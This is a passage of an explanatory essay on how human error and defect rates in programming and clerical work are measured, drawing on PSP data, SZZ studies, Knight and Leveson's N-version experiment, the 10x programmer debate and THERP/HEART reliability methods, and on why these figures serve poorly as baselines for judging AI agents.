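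The course defined a defect as any correction the program needed that someone discovered after finishing a stage of work. A typo that a developer fixed straight away didn't count, but the same typo did if it was found later by the compiler, which translates the code into a form the machine can run. Instructors told developers not to use ready-made library procedures, and to switch off their editors' live error checking so that as many defects as possible would be left to find later. *Are You a Superprogrammer?* notes that even incorrect comments count. The 120 therefore includes many slips that a modern editor would flag before the programmer finished the line.

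The records are good within those rules. Instructors reviewed each developer's data before accepting a task, and an earlier study that Shrikanth and colleagues cite put the error rate of manual collection at 5%, mostly from calculation and copying. But the reviews couldn't detect mistakes that a developer fixed without recording them.

Shrikanth and colleagues give a total of 124,521 defects, but that figure adds the 92,364 injected in design and coding to the 32,157 removed in testing, most of which must already be among the 92,364. The injected defects alone come to about seven per program across 13,560 programs. For programs of 100 to 200 lines, that is very roughly 34 to 68 per thousand lines, far below Humphrey's 120 for what appears to be the same course. The samples differ, and Humphrey may have averaged the developers' individual rates, which gives extra weight to people who write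 short programs with many defects. Whatever the reason for the gap, even the best source doesn't give a single rate at which human programmers inject defects.

Defect counts also varied by language, with developers using C# or Visual Basic recording the fewest, those using C or Java more, and those using C++ the most. On the last and hardest task, solutions in C and C# were of similar length, but the C# ones had fewer defects. Developers chose the language they knew best, so some of the difference may come from the developers rather than the languages. More years of experience did not reduce defects, so an agent's seller couldn't define a careful reference human just by specifying "ten years' experience".

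*Quality Is Free* reports that nearly a quarter of the defects found by developers following the PSP remain when unit testing, the testing of individual components, begins. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's applies similar figures to a product of 50,000 lines. At 100 defects per thousand lines, the programmers inject 5,000 defects. Compiling catches about half, leaving 2,500, and unit testing catches about half of those at two or three an hour. The last 1,250 take 10 to 20 hours each to find in system-level testing, or at least 12,500 hours. This calculation assumes that testers eventually find every defect, so it is a better guide to how long defects take to find than to how many go undetected.

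Ten classroom exercises are a small part of software work. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) describes defect and effort records from industrial projects whose teams used a related method, the Team Software Process (TSP). These records are closer to ordinary work, but the dataset covers only projects whose developers used particular software-checking tools, so it is not a sample of programmers in general.

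### Figures for delivered software

Figures for delivered software are more familiar and harder to trace. Many people quote Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*, but they give different numbers. The blog post *Bugs per lines of code* (2007) gives his industry average as "about 15 - 50 errors per 1000 lines of delivered code". Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, quote a range of 1 to 25 from the 2004 edition. Ten errors per thousand lines of delivered code would be better than average by the first figure but within the average range by the second.

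Neither quotation gives a source for the range, but the blog post credits a 1992 work by Moore for McConnell's figures on Microsoft, which had 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in released products. If testing found all of those 10 to 20 defects, it caught at least 95% of the total. These figures are more useful than the industry range because they come from a named company and separate defects found in testing from those in released products, but they are more than thirty years old.

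McConnell also remarks that projects with ten times as many errors as his range tend not to be reported, and are probably never finished. Any average for delivered software therefore leaves out projects that were never delivered, whereas an agent tested on every task it attempts has its failures counted.

The other common source is Capers Jones, a consultant who has published defect figures since at least 1991. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, he puts the American average in about 2012 at 5.00 defects per function point, a unit that measures how much a program does for its users regardless of how many lines of code it takes. The best projects were below 2.00, and projects that ended in litigation over quality could exceed 7.00. These totals include defects that were later removed, so they estimate how many were injected. Of the 5.00, 1.75 come from writing code, 1.25 from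 design, 1.00 from requirements, 0.60 from documents and 0.40 from bad fixes. A comparison that gave an agent and a person a finished design and counted their coding errors would therefore cover only about a third of the defects Jones counts.

Jones's numbers are hard to check. The software researchers Fenton and Neil, whom Bugayenko quotes, describe an earlier set as "reportedly based on large amounts of data from different commercial sources". Other publications also reuse Jones's data. SEI's collection includes a chart of delivered defects for organisations at each level of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a five-level rating of how well an organisation manages its software process. The chart, converted from figures Jones published in 2000, shows 7.5 defects per thousand lines at level 1 and 1.05 at level 5. *Latent Defects* converts his later data into lines of C, using more data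 he sent its author privately. Jones's numbers, the SEI chart and *Latent Defects* are therefore not three independent sources.

The chart still suggests that working methods affect defect rates, because organisations at opposite ends of the scale differ by a factor of seven and are rated on how they work, not on how talented their programmers are. Humphrey also cites a study of 20 TSP teams whose products had 100 times fewer defects than average industrial products. The study came from the institute that developed TSP, and the teams supplied their own data, so the factor of 100 is probably too high. But if checks and working habits account for even part of such differences, delivered-defect rates are a poor measure of how often a programmer makes mistakes.

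### The share of changes that fail

Many companies now count failed releases instead of defects per line. Their usual measure is the change failure rate, the share of changes put into live use that cause a failure and need prompt repair, for example by undoing the change. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, popularised the rate. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). A survey of this size covers many kinds of employer, but its failure rates come from respondents' answers rather than company logs.

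Harvey and DeBellis's main conclusion is that AI amplifies what a team already does, so strong teams improve and struggling teams' problems get worse. If that is right, the same agent could be associated with a lower failure rate at one company and a higher rate at another, and a national average would be a poor test of the agent.

Some companies that sell engineering measurement quote such an average anyway. DX's *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* uses an industry benchmark failure rate of 4% and finds that many organisations are now three percentage points above or below it. An organisation at 7% has seven times the failure rate of one at 1%.

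The failure rate also depends on how much code a team puts in each release. Suppose a team releases 1,000 small changes in a year and 20 of them fail, a rate of 2%. If it had bundled the same code into 100 larger releases, and the 20 faults had ended up in different ones, the rate would have been 20%. An agent that splits its work into many small changes could therefore have a lower failure rate than a human team without being more reliable.

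### Blaming the right change

A company has to know who introduced each fault before it can compare an agent with people working on the same product. Most software projects keep a history of their commits, which are saved sets of changes with an author and a date. Researchers usually search this history with SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005.

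The SZZ algorithm starts with a commit that fixed a bug and finds the earlier commit that last touched each line the fix changed or deleted. It identifies those earlier commits as the source of the bug, except any made after the bug was reported. This works if one programmer writes a wrong line and another later corrects it, but if someone reformatted the line in between, the algorithm identifies the reformatting commit instead.

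Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, measured how often SZZ goes wrong. To find bugs whose origin was known, they searched 19.6 million commits for messages in which a developer said that a fix repaired a bug introduced by a particular earlier commit. They confirmed 1,930 such fixes by hand and ran nine versions of SZZ on the 1,115 written in languages that their tools supported.

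The basic version of SZZ found 69% of the bug-introducing commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced the bug. The best version overall flags only the most recent candidate. Between 64% and 73% of the commits it flagged were bug-introducing, depending on the sample and on whether it ignored commits made after the bug report, but it found only 56% or 57% of all such commits. One widely available tool found 72% of them, but fewer than one in ten of the commits it flagged had introduced the bug. These results are for bugs whose origin a developer had already identified, and SZZ may do worse on more obscure ones.

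*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used a larger set of known bug-causing commits. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, routinely label a fix with the commit that caused the problem, and other developers review the label. On 76,046 such pairs, each of the six versions of SZZ found between 40% and 60% of the bug-causing commits, and 40% to 60% of the commits it flagged were correct. About 17% of the fixes couldn't be traced, in most cases because they only added lines, which left SZZ no earlier lines to look up. In more than 13% of the pairs, the bug-causing commit and the fix had no file in common. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to update one of them, so the fix was in a file that the original commit hadn't touched.

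Before SZZ can trace a bug to the commit that introduced it, it has to identify which commits are bug fixes, and it often gets this wrong. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) checked this step on 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were correct, and it missed about a fifth of the true ones. This was partly because developers had mislabelled issue reports. For every 100 reports they correctly labelled as bugs, they had labelled another 74 as bugs that were something else, such as requests for improvements.

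Newer tools have not solved this. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) built 279 artificial project histories with known answers and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. PyDriller, a popular tool, got 161 right. A rule that always blamed the second commit, without looking at the code, got 160 right, though many of them were different cases from PyDriller's. No configuration solved any of the 17 cases in which the original programmer had left something out or wrongly deleted it. Because the histories are artificial, these scores don't estimate accuracy on real projects, but they do show which kinds of mistake the tools miss.

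Errors in SZZ matter more because there is little reason to expect them to affect agents and people equally. If agents more often forget a necessary check while people more often write a wrong line, SZZ will miss more of the agents' mistakes. If agents reformat or move a lot of existing code, SZZ will attribute people's old mistakes to them. The evidence is much better when developers themselves identify the commit that introduced a bug, as Linux developers do.

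### Why the figures do not combine

The table shows why these numbers can't be read as a single sequence in which programmers inject 120 defects and customers receive one or two.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 120 per thousand lines | Faults that developers logged in training exercises | SEI |
| 15 to 50 per thousand lines | Errors in delivered software | McConnell, in *Bugs per lines of code* |
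| 1 to 25 per thousand lines | Errors in delivered software | McConnell, in Bugayenko |
| 0.5 per thousand lines | Defects in Microsoft's released products | Moore, cited by McConnell |
| 7.5 and 1.05 per thousand lines | Defects delivered by organisations at CMM levels 1 and 5 | Capers Jones, in SEI |
| 5.00 per function point | Defects from all stages, including documents | Jones |
| 4% of changes | Changes that fail in live use | DX |

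The rows use different definitions of a defect. The first includes typos that the compiler caught, and the last includes only changes that went wrong in live use. Bugayenko gives an extreme case from his own open-source projects, dividing the number of reports in each project's tracker by the size of its code. His four Java projects have between 40 and 58 reports per thousand lines. A style sheet for web pages has 227, because it has collected 227 reports and is only about a thousand lines long.

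Measuring defects per line of code also makes wordy programs look better. Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, calls lines of code a hazardous way to compare quality and prefers function points. If one language needs 100 lines for a function point and another needs 50, his figure of 1.75 coding defects per function point becomes 17.5 per thousand lines in the first and 35 in the second. Even within one language, defect density can depend on how programmers divide up their code. Several studies that Bugayenko quotes found higher densities in smaller files or modules.

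Whether a defect is discovered depends on how many people use the program and how hard anyone looks for faults. In a mailing-list discussion of Humphrey's data, *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects* (2021), Derek Jones (not the same person as Capers Jones) argued that defects per thousand lines are meaningless without data on usage. Software with no users can have a density of zero, while software with millions of users will have many reported defects. Humphrey mentions a program that had supported a website for more than two years before a security audit found 17 defects in it, 16 of which were security flaws. The program already had those defects before the audit, but its recorded density was lower. According to a guide to software measures from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which Bugayenko quotes, a low density can mean either a good product or a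 poor inspection.

These densities also count a misspelt label the same as a fault that deletes customers' records. Another participant in the mailing-list discussion recalled research showing that many hidden defects each cause trouble only once in tens of thousands of hours of use. A program with many such defects could fail less often than one with a single defect in a function that everybody uses. Fenton and Neil therefore warned against treating fault density as a failure rate.

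### Which claims these rates could support

The PSP data could support the narrow claim that an agent makes fewer mistakes than a trained developer when writing small, fully specified programs. A tester could give the agent the same ten tasks, in the same languages and with the same ban on library procedures, and compare its results with those of the average developer or the top 10%. The tester would also have to decide when to start counting errors. PSP developers logged every error they found after finishing a stage, so an error that an agent finds by compiling its code and then fixes should also count as a defect. An agent's record of its commands would make such errors easy to find, perhaps easier than in a person's log.

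An agent's win in this comparison would not prove much, because the programmers worked between 1995 and 2006 with their editors' error checking switched off, and the agent may have seen the exercises in training. A fairer test would need new tasks, developers using current tools, and someone other than the developers to count the mistakes. Developers who know that their employer is comparing them with an agent have a reason to record fewer of their own mistakes. Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspections at IBM, insisted that managers should never use inspection results to appraise programmers.

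Escaped defects can support a different claim, that a company's software is no worse since it started using an agent. The company would compare similar products or periods, with the same reviews and tests, similar numbers of users and the same length of time for faults to appear. It would count serious faults separately. Change failure rates could support the same kind of claim if the changes were of similar size and the company used the same definition of failure throughout. Both rates measure the agent together with the people and tools that check its work.

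A seller who wants customers to stop reviewing an agent's work can't rely on such a result. In the first illustrative team, programmers injected 50 defects per thousand lines, and the review caught 60% of the defects that reached it. If the company drops the review, nothing else changes, and the agent injects defects at the same rate as the programmers, the company will release 5 defects per thousand lines instead of 2. To get back to 2, the agent would have to inject only 20. The company can do this calculation only if it knows its own injection rate and how much each check catches, which it can't get from the industry ranges.

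Automated scans could hold one of these conditions constant, because the same tool can inspect code from agents and people equally closely. Coverity, for example, scans open-source projects and reports suspected defects per thousand lines. Bugayenko quotes research by Nagappan and Ball, which found that defect densities from automated analysis correlated with those found in testing before release. A scan could therefore help compare an agent's code with human code written for the same task in the same language. It would still miss faults that its rules don't cover, including code that runs without errors but does something the customer never asked for.

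## Experiments in which several people built the same program

Most defect records cover people who wrote different programs, so a high count may reflect a hard task rather than a careless programmer. The Personal Software Process exercises avoid this problem by having everyone write the same ten programs, but they rely on programmers to report their own mistakes. A few researchers have given several people or companies the same specification and tested the resulting programs. Their results show how much competent programmers differ, and so whether "as good as a competent programmer" describes a narrow or wide range of performance.

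### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail independently, so that two of them rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption, 15 years before Knight and Leveson's task force reported on licensing.

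Students in graduate and final-year classes at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and had 15 sample cases with answers to help them debug. To be accepted, a version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson ran every accepted version on a million further cases and compared its output with that of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a case as a failure if any of 241 values was wrong, although only the launch decision would matter in real use.

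Six programs never failed. The others failed between 2 and 9,656 times per million cases, so even the worst was right in 99% of cases. The median was 97 failures per million, but the mean was 702 because the worst program produced half of all the failures. Without that program, the mean would have been 358.

A seller could exploit the gap between these averages. If an agent's program failed 300 times, its failure rate would be less than half the human mean, but 18 of the 27 students wrote more reliable programs.

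The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults across all the programs. The program with the most faults, seven, failed 883 times, while another with only three failed 9,656 times. In one program, a single wrong variable name caused 1,297 failures.

This experiment is about the closest software has come to a human failure rate per demand, where a demand is each time the program must produce an answer. All the programs received the same inputs, and a computer checked every output, so nobody had to decide which failures were worth reporting, whereas the Waymo researchers had to make that decision about crashes.

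The rate describes finished programs, not how often the students made mistakes while writing them. The rate also depends on the entry test. If the 200 acceptance cases resembled the later million, a program that failed on one case in 20 had almost no chance of passing, while the worst accepted program had about a one in seven chance. With only 20 acceptance cases, more bad programs would have passed and the human failure rate would probably have been higher. Anyone comparing an agent with these students would have to give the agent the same sample cases and entry test, and count how many attempts it needed to pass.

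The figures are weak evidence about larger or vaguer tasks. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems arise where components connect. Other researchers had used the problem in an earlier experiment, which exposed ambiguities that Knight and Leveson then removed from the specification. The students therefore didn't have to work out what a customer wanted. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees.

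### Mistakes that people share

The programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Bad habits learned from one teacher can't fully explain the shared failures, because programs from both universities failed on the same inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the specification required programs to detect when three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

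Because of these shared mistakes, a human failure rate depends on the test cases as well as on the people. A test with many nearly straight lines would make several competent programmers look worse at once. Shared mistakes also make a second opinion less valuable, because a reviewer may have the same misconception as the author. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still considered the question of correlated faults debatable after a later experiment. But the dispute is mainly about whether voting works, which doesn't affect the failure rates of the 27 individual programs.

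*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many programs from one specification. A researcher could now collect 27 versions from an agent at little cost, but would still have to recruit and pay 27 people for the comparison. The researcher would also need a new problem, because Knight and Leveson published their full specification and it may be in the agent's training data.

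### Four companies, one system

Professional teams can differ in more than how often their programs fail. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes how Simula Research Laboratory in Norway hired four companies to each build the same web system at the same time. The system was to keep track of Simula's research studies. Simula sent the specification to 81 consultancies, and 35 bid. Each team had two developers and a project manager. The developers had at least three years of programming education and three years of industry experience, and all the teams used Java.

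The most expensive of the four companies, D, charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest, C. But C needed 155 hours of Simula's staff time, compared with 85 to 108 for the others. Adding that time at 60 euros an hour reduces the ratio to 3.4. Anda and colleagues deliberately chose companies with very different prices, so these four don't show how widely prices vary in the industry.

Every company delivered late. The table gives the researchers' ratings.

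| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Second lowest | Second highest | Lowest | Highest |
| Keeping to schedule | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Total time taken | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Reliability | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Usability | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Maintainability | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |

The companies rank differently from row to row. Company A's system was more reliable than D's, but D finished sooner and kept closer to its schedule. Company B charged more than A for a system that was harder to use and maintain. B would have been a reasonable choice for a client who needed few failures in the first year, but not for one who expected to extend the system for a decade.

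The reliability ratings come from defects that appeared in use, with each level of severity counting twice as much as the one below. The systems scored between 10 and 31, where lower is better. Anda and colleagues concede that there were few defects, so the ratings could easily change. Only one defect appeared in more than one system. This doesn't necessarily contradict Knight and Leveson's result, because ordinary use tests a system much less thoroughly than their million test cases did, and the systems may have shared faults that nobody found.

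The four systems' usability scores differed less, ranging from 84 to 117. This may be because Simula specified usability in more detail than reliability or maintainability. If so, competent people's work varies more when the request is vague, and a human baseline measured on precise specifications will not apply to the loosely worded requests developers often receive.

Some of the differences also came from the particular circumstances of the project. Company A's manager was tempted to cancel halfway through to avoid losing more money, but carried on to protect the company's reputation, so Simula got a better system than it had paid for. Company B took its design method from a textbook, and the researchers suspect it did so because it thought Simula expected this. Each company built the system only once, and either might have done quite differently on a second attempt.

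### The tenfold programmer

The popular claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others goes back to an experiment designed to compare two ways of using a computer. In 1968 most programmers handed in their work and waited for a computer to run it, and managers were deciding whether to pay for systems that programmers could use directly from a terminal. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant had twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each write one program to evaluate algebraic equations and another to find the way through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program at a terminal and the other offline, with a two-hour wait for each result.

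Debugging was faster at the terminal, but the differences between individuals attracted more attention. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The ratio for the maze program was 26 to 1. Coding times varied by 16 to 1 on the algebra program and 25 to 1 on the maze program.

The ratio of 28 to 1 is misleading because it combines people who worked at a terminal with people who worked offline, and because the recorded hours include time spent waiting for results (Prechelt, 1999, *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*). Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve people wrote in assembly language, which requires much more detailed instructions than the language the others used. Leaving them out reduces the largest ratio to 9.5 to 1. *Programmer Variability* (Dickey, 1981) had already made similar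 corrections, but people kept quoting the original figure.

Even the ratio of 9.5 to 1 compares the best person with the worst, and that ratio tends to grow with the size of the group because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. Prechelt prefers to split a group into a faster and a slower half and compare the median of each. In the 1,491 work times he collected from 614 people on 61 tasks, the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half. He cites a 1984 study in which DeMarco and Lister found a ratio of 1.9 among 166 professionals from 35 organisations. In Prechelt's data, people differed more when writing programs than when reviewing or maintaining them, and in a few groups the slowest person still took more than 10 times as long as the fastest.

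In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell defends the older claim and calls tenfold differences one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. He and Prechelt may both be right, since a group can have a tenfold gap between its extremes and only a twofold gap between its halves. Prechelt later wrote in *The Mythical 10x Programmer* (2019) that the answer depends "to a shocking degree" on what the question means. The choice of ratio matters to an agent's seller because an agent that works three times as fast as the slowest person in a group may still be slower than most of the others.

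Prechelt's ratios also measure only time. In many of the experiments, some people finished quickly because they did worse work, so a fast programmer in his data is not necessarily a good one. Most of his subjects were computer science students, and he suspects differences are larger in workplaces, where people have more varied training.

### One person on different days

If each person does a task only once, nobody can tell whether the slow ones are slow programmers or had a bad day. Suppose two equally good programmers each take two hours on a good day and six on a bad one, and good and bad days are equally common. If each does one task, half the time one will appear three times as fast as the other. Knight and Leveson's experiment has the same limitation, because each student wrote only one program.

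Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute had data that could separate the two explanations. He had taught the Personal Software Process, according to the website InApps, so he had years of records of the same people completing one exercise after another. *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020; first published in 2019) challenges the idea that some programmers are inherently far more productive. In an article reposted by Nexus Decode as *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he attributes most of the differences to a few very low performances. The same person's productivity varied widely from day to day, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*. After allowing for both, the gap between top and ordinary performers was fairly small.

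This undermines any comparison based on a single attempt by each person. If a company compares its agent with one engineer on one afternoon, the result may mostly reflect how well the engineer happened to work that afternoon. It doesn't mean that programmers are interchangeable, because the exercises gave people little chance to show the judgement that a large project needs.

### What a human baseline would have to report

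A useful baseline would require measuring many people, each on several tasks. People who repeated one task would remember their earlier solution, and Anda and colleagues note that even the same team would gain experience from one identical project to the next. Researchers would therefore need different tasks of similar difficulty and would have to vary their order. They could run an agent on the same task repeatedly, as long as it kept no memory of earlier attempts, but should also give it the full set of tasks that people did.

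The results should be a distribution rather than an average, and should include the median person, the best and worst tenths of the group, and how much each person varied between attempts. Measuring the worst results requires the largest sample, since one student out of 27 produced half the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The agent's results should take the same form, because an agent that usually does well but occasionally writes a very bad program could have the same average as a person who is consistently mediocre.

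Reliability, maintainability, time and cost should each have their own distribution. Combining them into one score requires deciding how much weight each gets, and the ranking of Simula's four companies would depend on that decision. With separate distributions, a seller could make a claim that a buyer can check, for example that, on new, fully specified programs of up to a thousand lines, nine out of ten of its agent's attempts fail less often than the median professional's program. The seller would have to make separate claims about maintainability and about longer or less clearly specified work.

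## Human error probabilities for clerical and operations work

None of these experiments measured how often people make mistakes on a single small step, such as copying a figure from one screen to another. Nuclear engineers needed such error rates because a plant's safety depends on its operators as well as its equipment. They developed human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to make mistakes on specified tasks. It is the best-developed attempt to estimate error rates for routine human work. Companies use AI agents for programming, which HRA wasn't designed for, but they also use them to fill in forms and follow written operating procedures, which is much closer to the work HRA covers.

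Risktec's *Error Tapping* (2022) defines a human error probability as the number of errors people make on a given task divided by the number of opportunities for error. If clerks fill in 10,000 date fields and get 30 wrong, the probability is 0.003.

Counting the opportunities for error is often harder than counting the errors. CAHR, a German method, uses a database of about 220 analysed events, initially from nuclear plants. To find out how often operators forget to open a valve, an analyst compares the number of events in which someone forgot with the number that involved opening a valve. But the database leaves out the many times operators open valves without incident. Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA*, conclude that calculating error rates without data on successes needs closer review. Opportunities are easier to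 count for AI agents, since a log can record every attempt.

Safety engineers put human error probabilities into the same diagrams as equipment failures. In a made-up example from Chandler and colleagues, a crew has to diagnose a fault and then correct it, with error probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003. Either error is enough for the crew to fail, so its probability of failure is about 0.004. The engineers can then see whether the crew or the equipment contributes more to the risk.

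Bell and Holroyd (2009) examined 35 methods in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, and judged 17 potentially useful. Two of the best-known methods, THERP and HEART, estimate error probabilities in quite different ways.

### Adding up the steps

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) divides a job into small steps. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Its draft manual is Swain and Guttmann (1980), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

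An analyst begins by reading the procedures and walking through them with the people who use them. For each step, the analyst looks up an error probability in the handbook's tables and adjusts it for local conditions, such as stress, and for the effect of one step on another. The analyst then draws an event tree, a branching diagram in which each step succeeds or fails, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure.

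In an invented example, a payroll clerk has to choose a file, enter a payment date and confirm a total, with error probabilities of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.001. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the job, the probability of failure is 1 − (0.997 × 0.99 × 0.999), or 0.01396. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.014. According to Bell and Holroyd, the handbook allows this shortcut when every probability is 0.01 or smaller.

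The clerk's error rate is therefore 1.4% per job, although no single step has a rate above 1%. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% per step would have a rate of about 1.5% over three steps, slightly worse than the clerk's. If a seller quoted only the per-step rate, the agent would seem far better than the clerk.

Training in THERP can last one or two weeks, and a full analysis needs a human reliability specialist, systems analysts and plant staff. SPAR-H, a simpler American method, starts from an error rate of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, then adjusts these rates for eight factors such as stress and available time.

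### When a second checker misses the same mistake

THERP also has a rule for mistakes that are not independent. Let N be the probability that a second person fails at a step when working alone. If the first person has already failed, the second person's probability of failure depends on how closely the two are connected:

| Dependence | Probability that the second person also fails | If N is 1% |
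|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

High dependence means that the second person in effect accepts the first person's answer half the time, at random, and checks properly the other half. Suppose a company receives 10,000 forms that each contain an error, and its first checker misses 1% of them, or 100. An independent second checker who also misses 1% would let one of those 100 through, while a highly dependent one would let through about 50.

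The formulas are exact, but the analyst has to judge the level of dependence. If the analyst rates two colleagues as moderately dependent instead of highly dependent, the estimated probability that both miss the same error falls by more than two thirds.

This rule applies when a company has one agent check another's work. Two copies of the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, just as several students in Knight and Leveson's experiment forgot the same case. High or complete dependence would then be a reasonable starting assumption. The company could instead measure the dependence by planting known errors in some forms and counting how many the second agent catches after the first has missed them.

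### Adjusting for conditions

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is much quicker than THERP because the assessor treats a whole task as one unit. Jerry Williams introduced it in 1985, when he worked for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The assessor chooses the best match from nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then looks through 38 error-producing conditions for any that apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. The assessor decides how much of the maximum to use, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates:

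error probability = nominal value × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

Each m is a condition's maximum multiplier and each p is the proportion of it that applies.

Suppose a clerk enters refunds, which is a routine, highly practised task with a nominal error probability of 0.02. The clerk is somewhat short of time. Time shortage has a maximum multiplier of 11, and the assessor applies 0.2 of it, which gives (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 3. The clerk is also fairly new. Inexperience has a maximum multiplier of 3, and applying 0.3 of it in the same formula gives 1.6. The estimate is 0.02 × 3 × 1.6 = 0.096, or nearly one error in every ten refunds.

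The nominal value also has a range, from 0.007 to 0.045. Multiplying both ends by 4.8 gives a range of about 3% to 22% for the refund clerk.

HFIDTC (2003), a British review of human factors methods, reprints HEART's list with some probabilities beside the wrong tasks. It gives 0.09 instead of 0.02 for the routine, highly practised task, and 0.02 for restoring a system by following procedures, for which Bell and Holroyd give 0.003. A missing row probably caused the errors. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note, gives 0.16 for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill, but HFIDTC's list omits that task and puts 0.16 beside the next one down. An assessor who relied on HFIDTC's list would estimate the refund clerk's error rate at 43% instead of 9.6%.

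Assessors can also reach different estimates without anyone making a mistake. If one rated the clerk's shortage of time at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the estimate would double to 19%. Adding conditions also raises the estimate. Bell and Holroyd calculate 0.11 for a task with a nominal value of 0.003 and three error-producing conditions. HFIDTC adds two conditions to the same example, conflicting objectives and low morale, and gets 0.27. Bell and Holroyd also warn that assessors may count a condition twice, because some of the generic task descriptions already include it. For example, the description of one of HEART's simpler tasks includes haste, so an assessor who chose that task and then added time pressure would probably overestimate the probability of error.

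The multipliers come from experiments on people, but the evidence for them is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, screened about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 papers met their criteria. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose, including some for which they had found no new evidence either way. They raised the multiplier for having more people present than necessary to 1.2, largely because of one study in which learner drivers failed their test more often when another candidate was in the car. Williams invented HEART and his company helped to fund the review, so an independent team might have been stricter.

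Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a later method based on HEART, keeps the maximum multiplier of 11 for time pressure but raises the maximum for inexperience from 3 to 8 and for having to unlearn an old technique from 6 to 24.

### How well the estimates match real errors

Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a third method, JHEDI, in a 1997 study. Thirty practitioners, ten per method, estimated error probabilities for the same 30 tasks without knowing the true values, which the researchers had. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, no method did better than the others, and Bell and Holroyd describe the accuracy as reasonable. HFIDTC adds that the correlation was significant for 23 of the 30 practitioners, but not for the other seven.

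A correlation also shows only that the assessor ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. An assessor who overestimated every probability tenfold could still have a perfect correlation. Chandler and colleagues quote more direct figures that Williams reported in 1988. About 70% of HEART estimates were within a factor of 10 of the measured value, and more than 85% were within a factor of 100. With two hours of training, assessors could expect to get about 80% within a factor of 10.

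If an estimate of 1% is within a factor of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. An estimate this rough can be good enough for a nuclear engineer, who may only need to know whether operator error is a bigger danger than pump failure, but it can't show that an agent with an error rate of 0.8% is better than a clerk whose estimated rate is 1%.

HEART also tends to overestimate how often people fail. This is a safe error when designing a plant, because it encourages extra precautions. But if a seller uses a HEART estimate as the human baseline, the bias makes the agent look better than it is.

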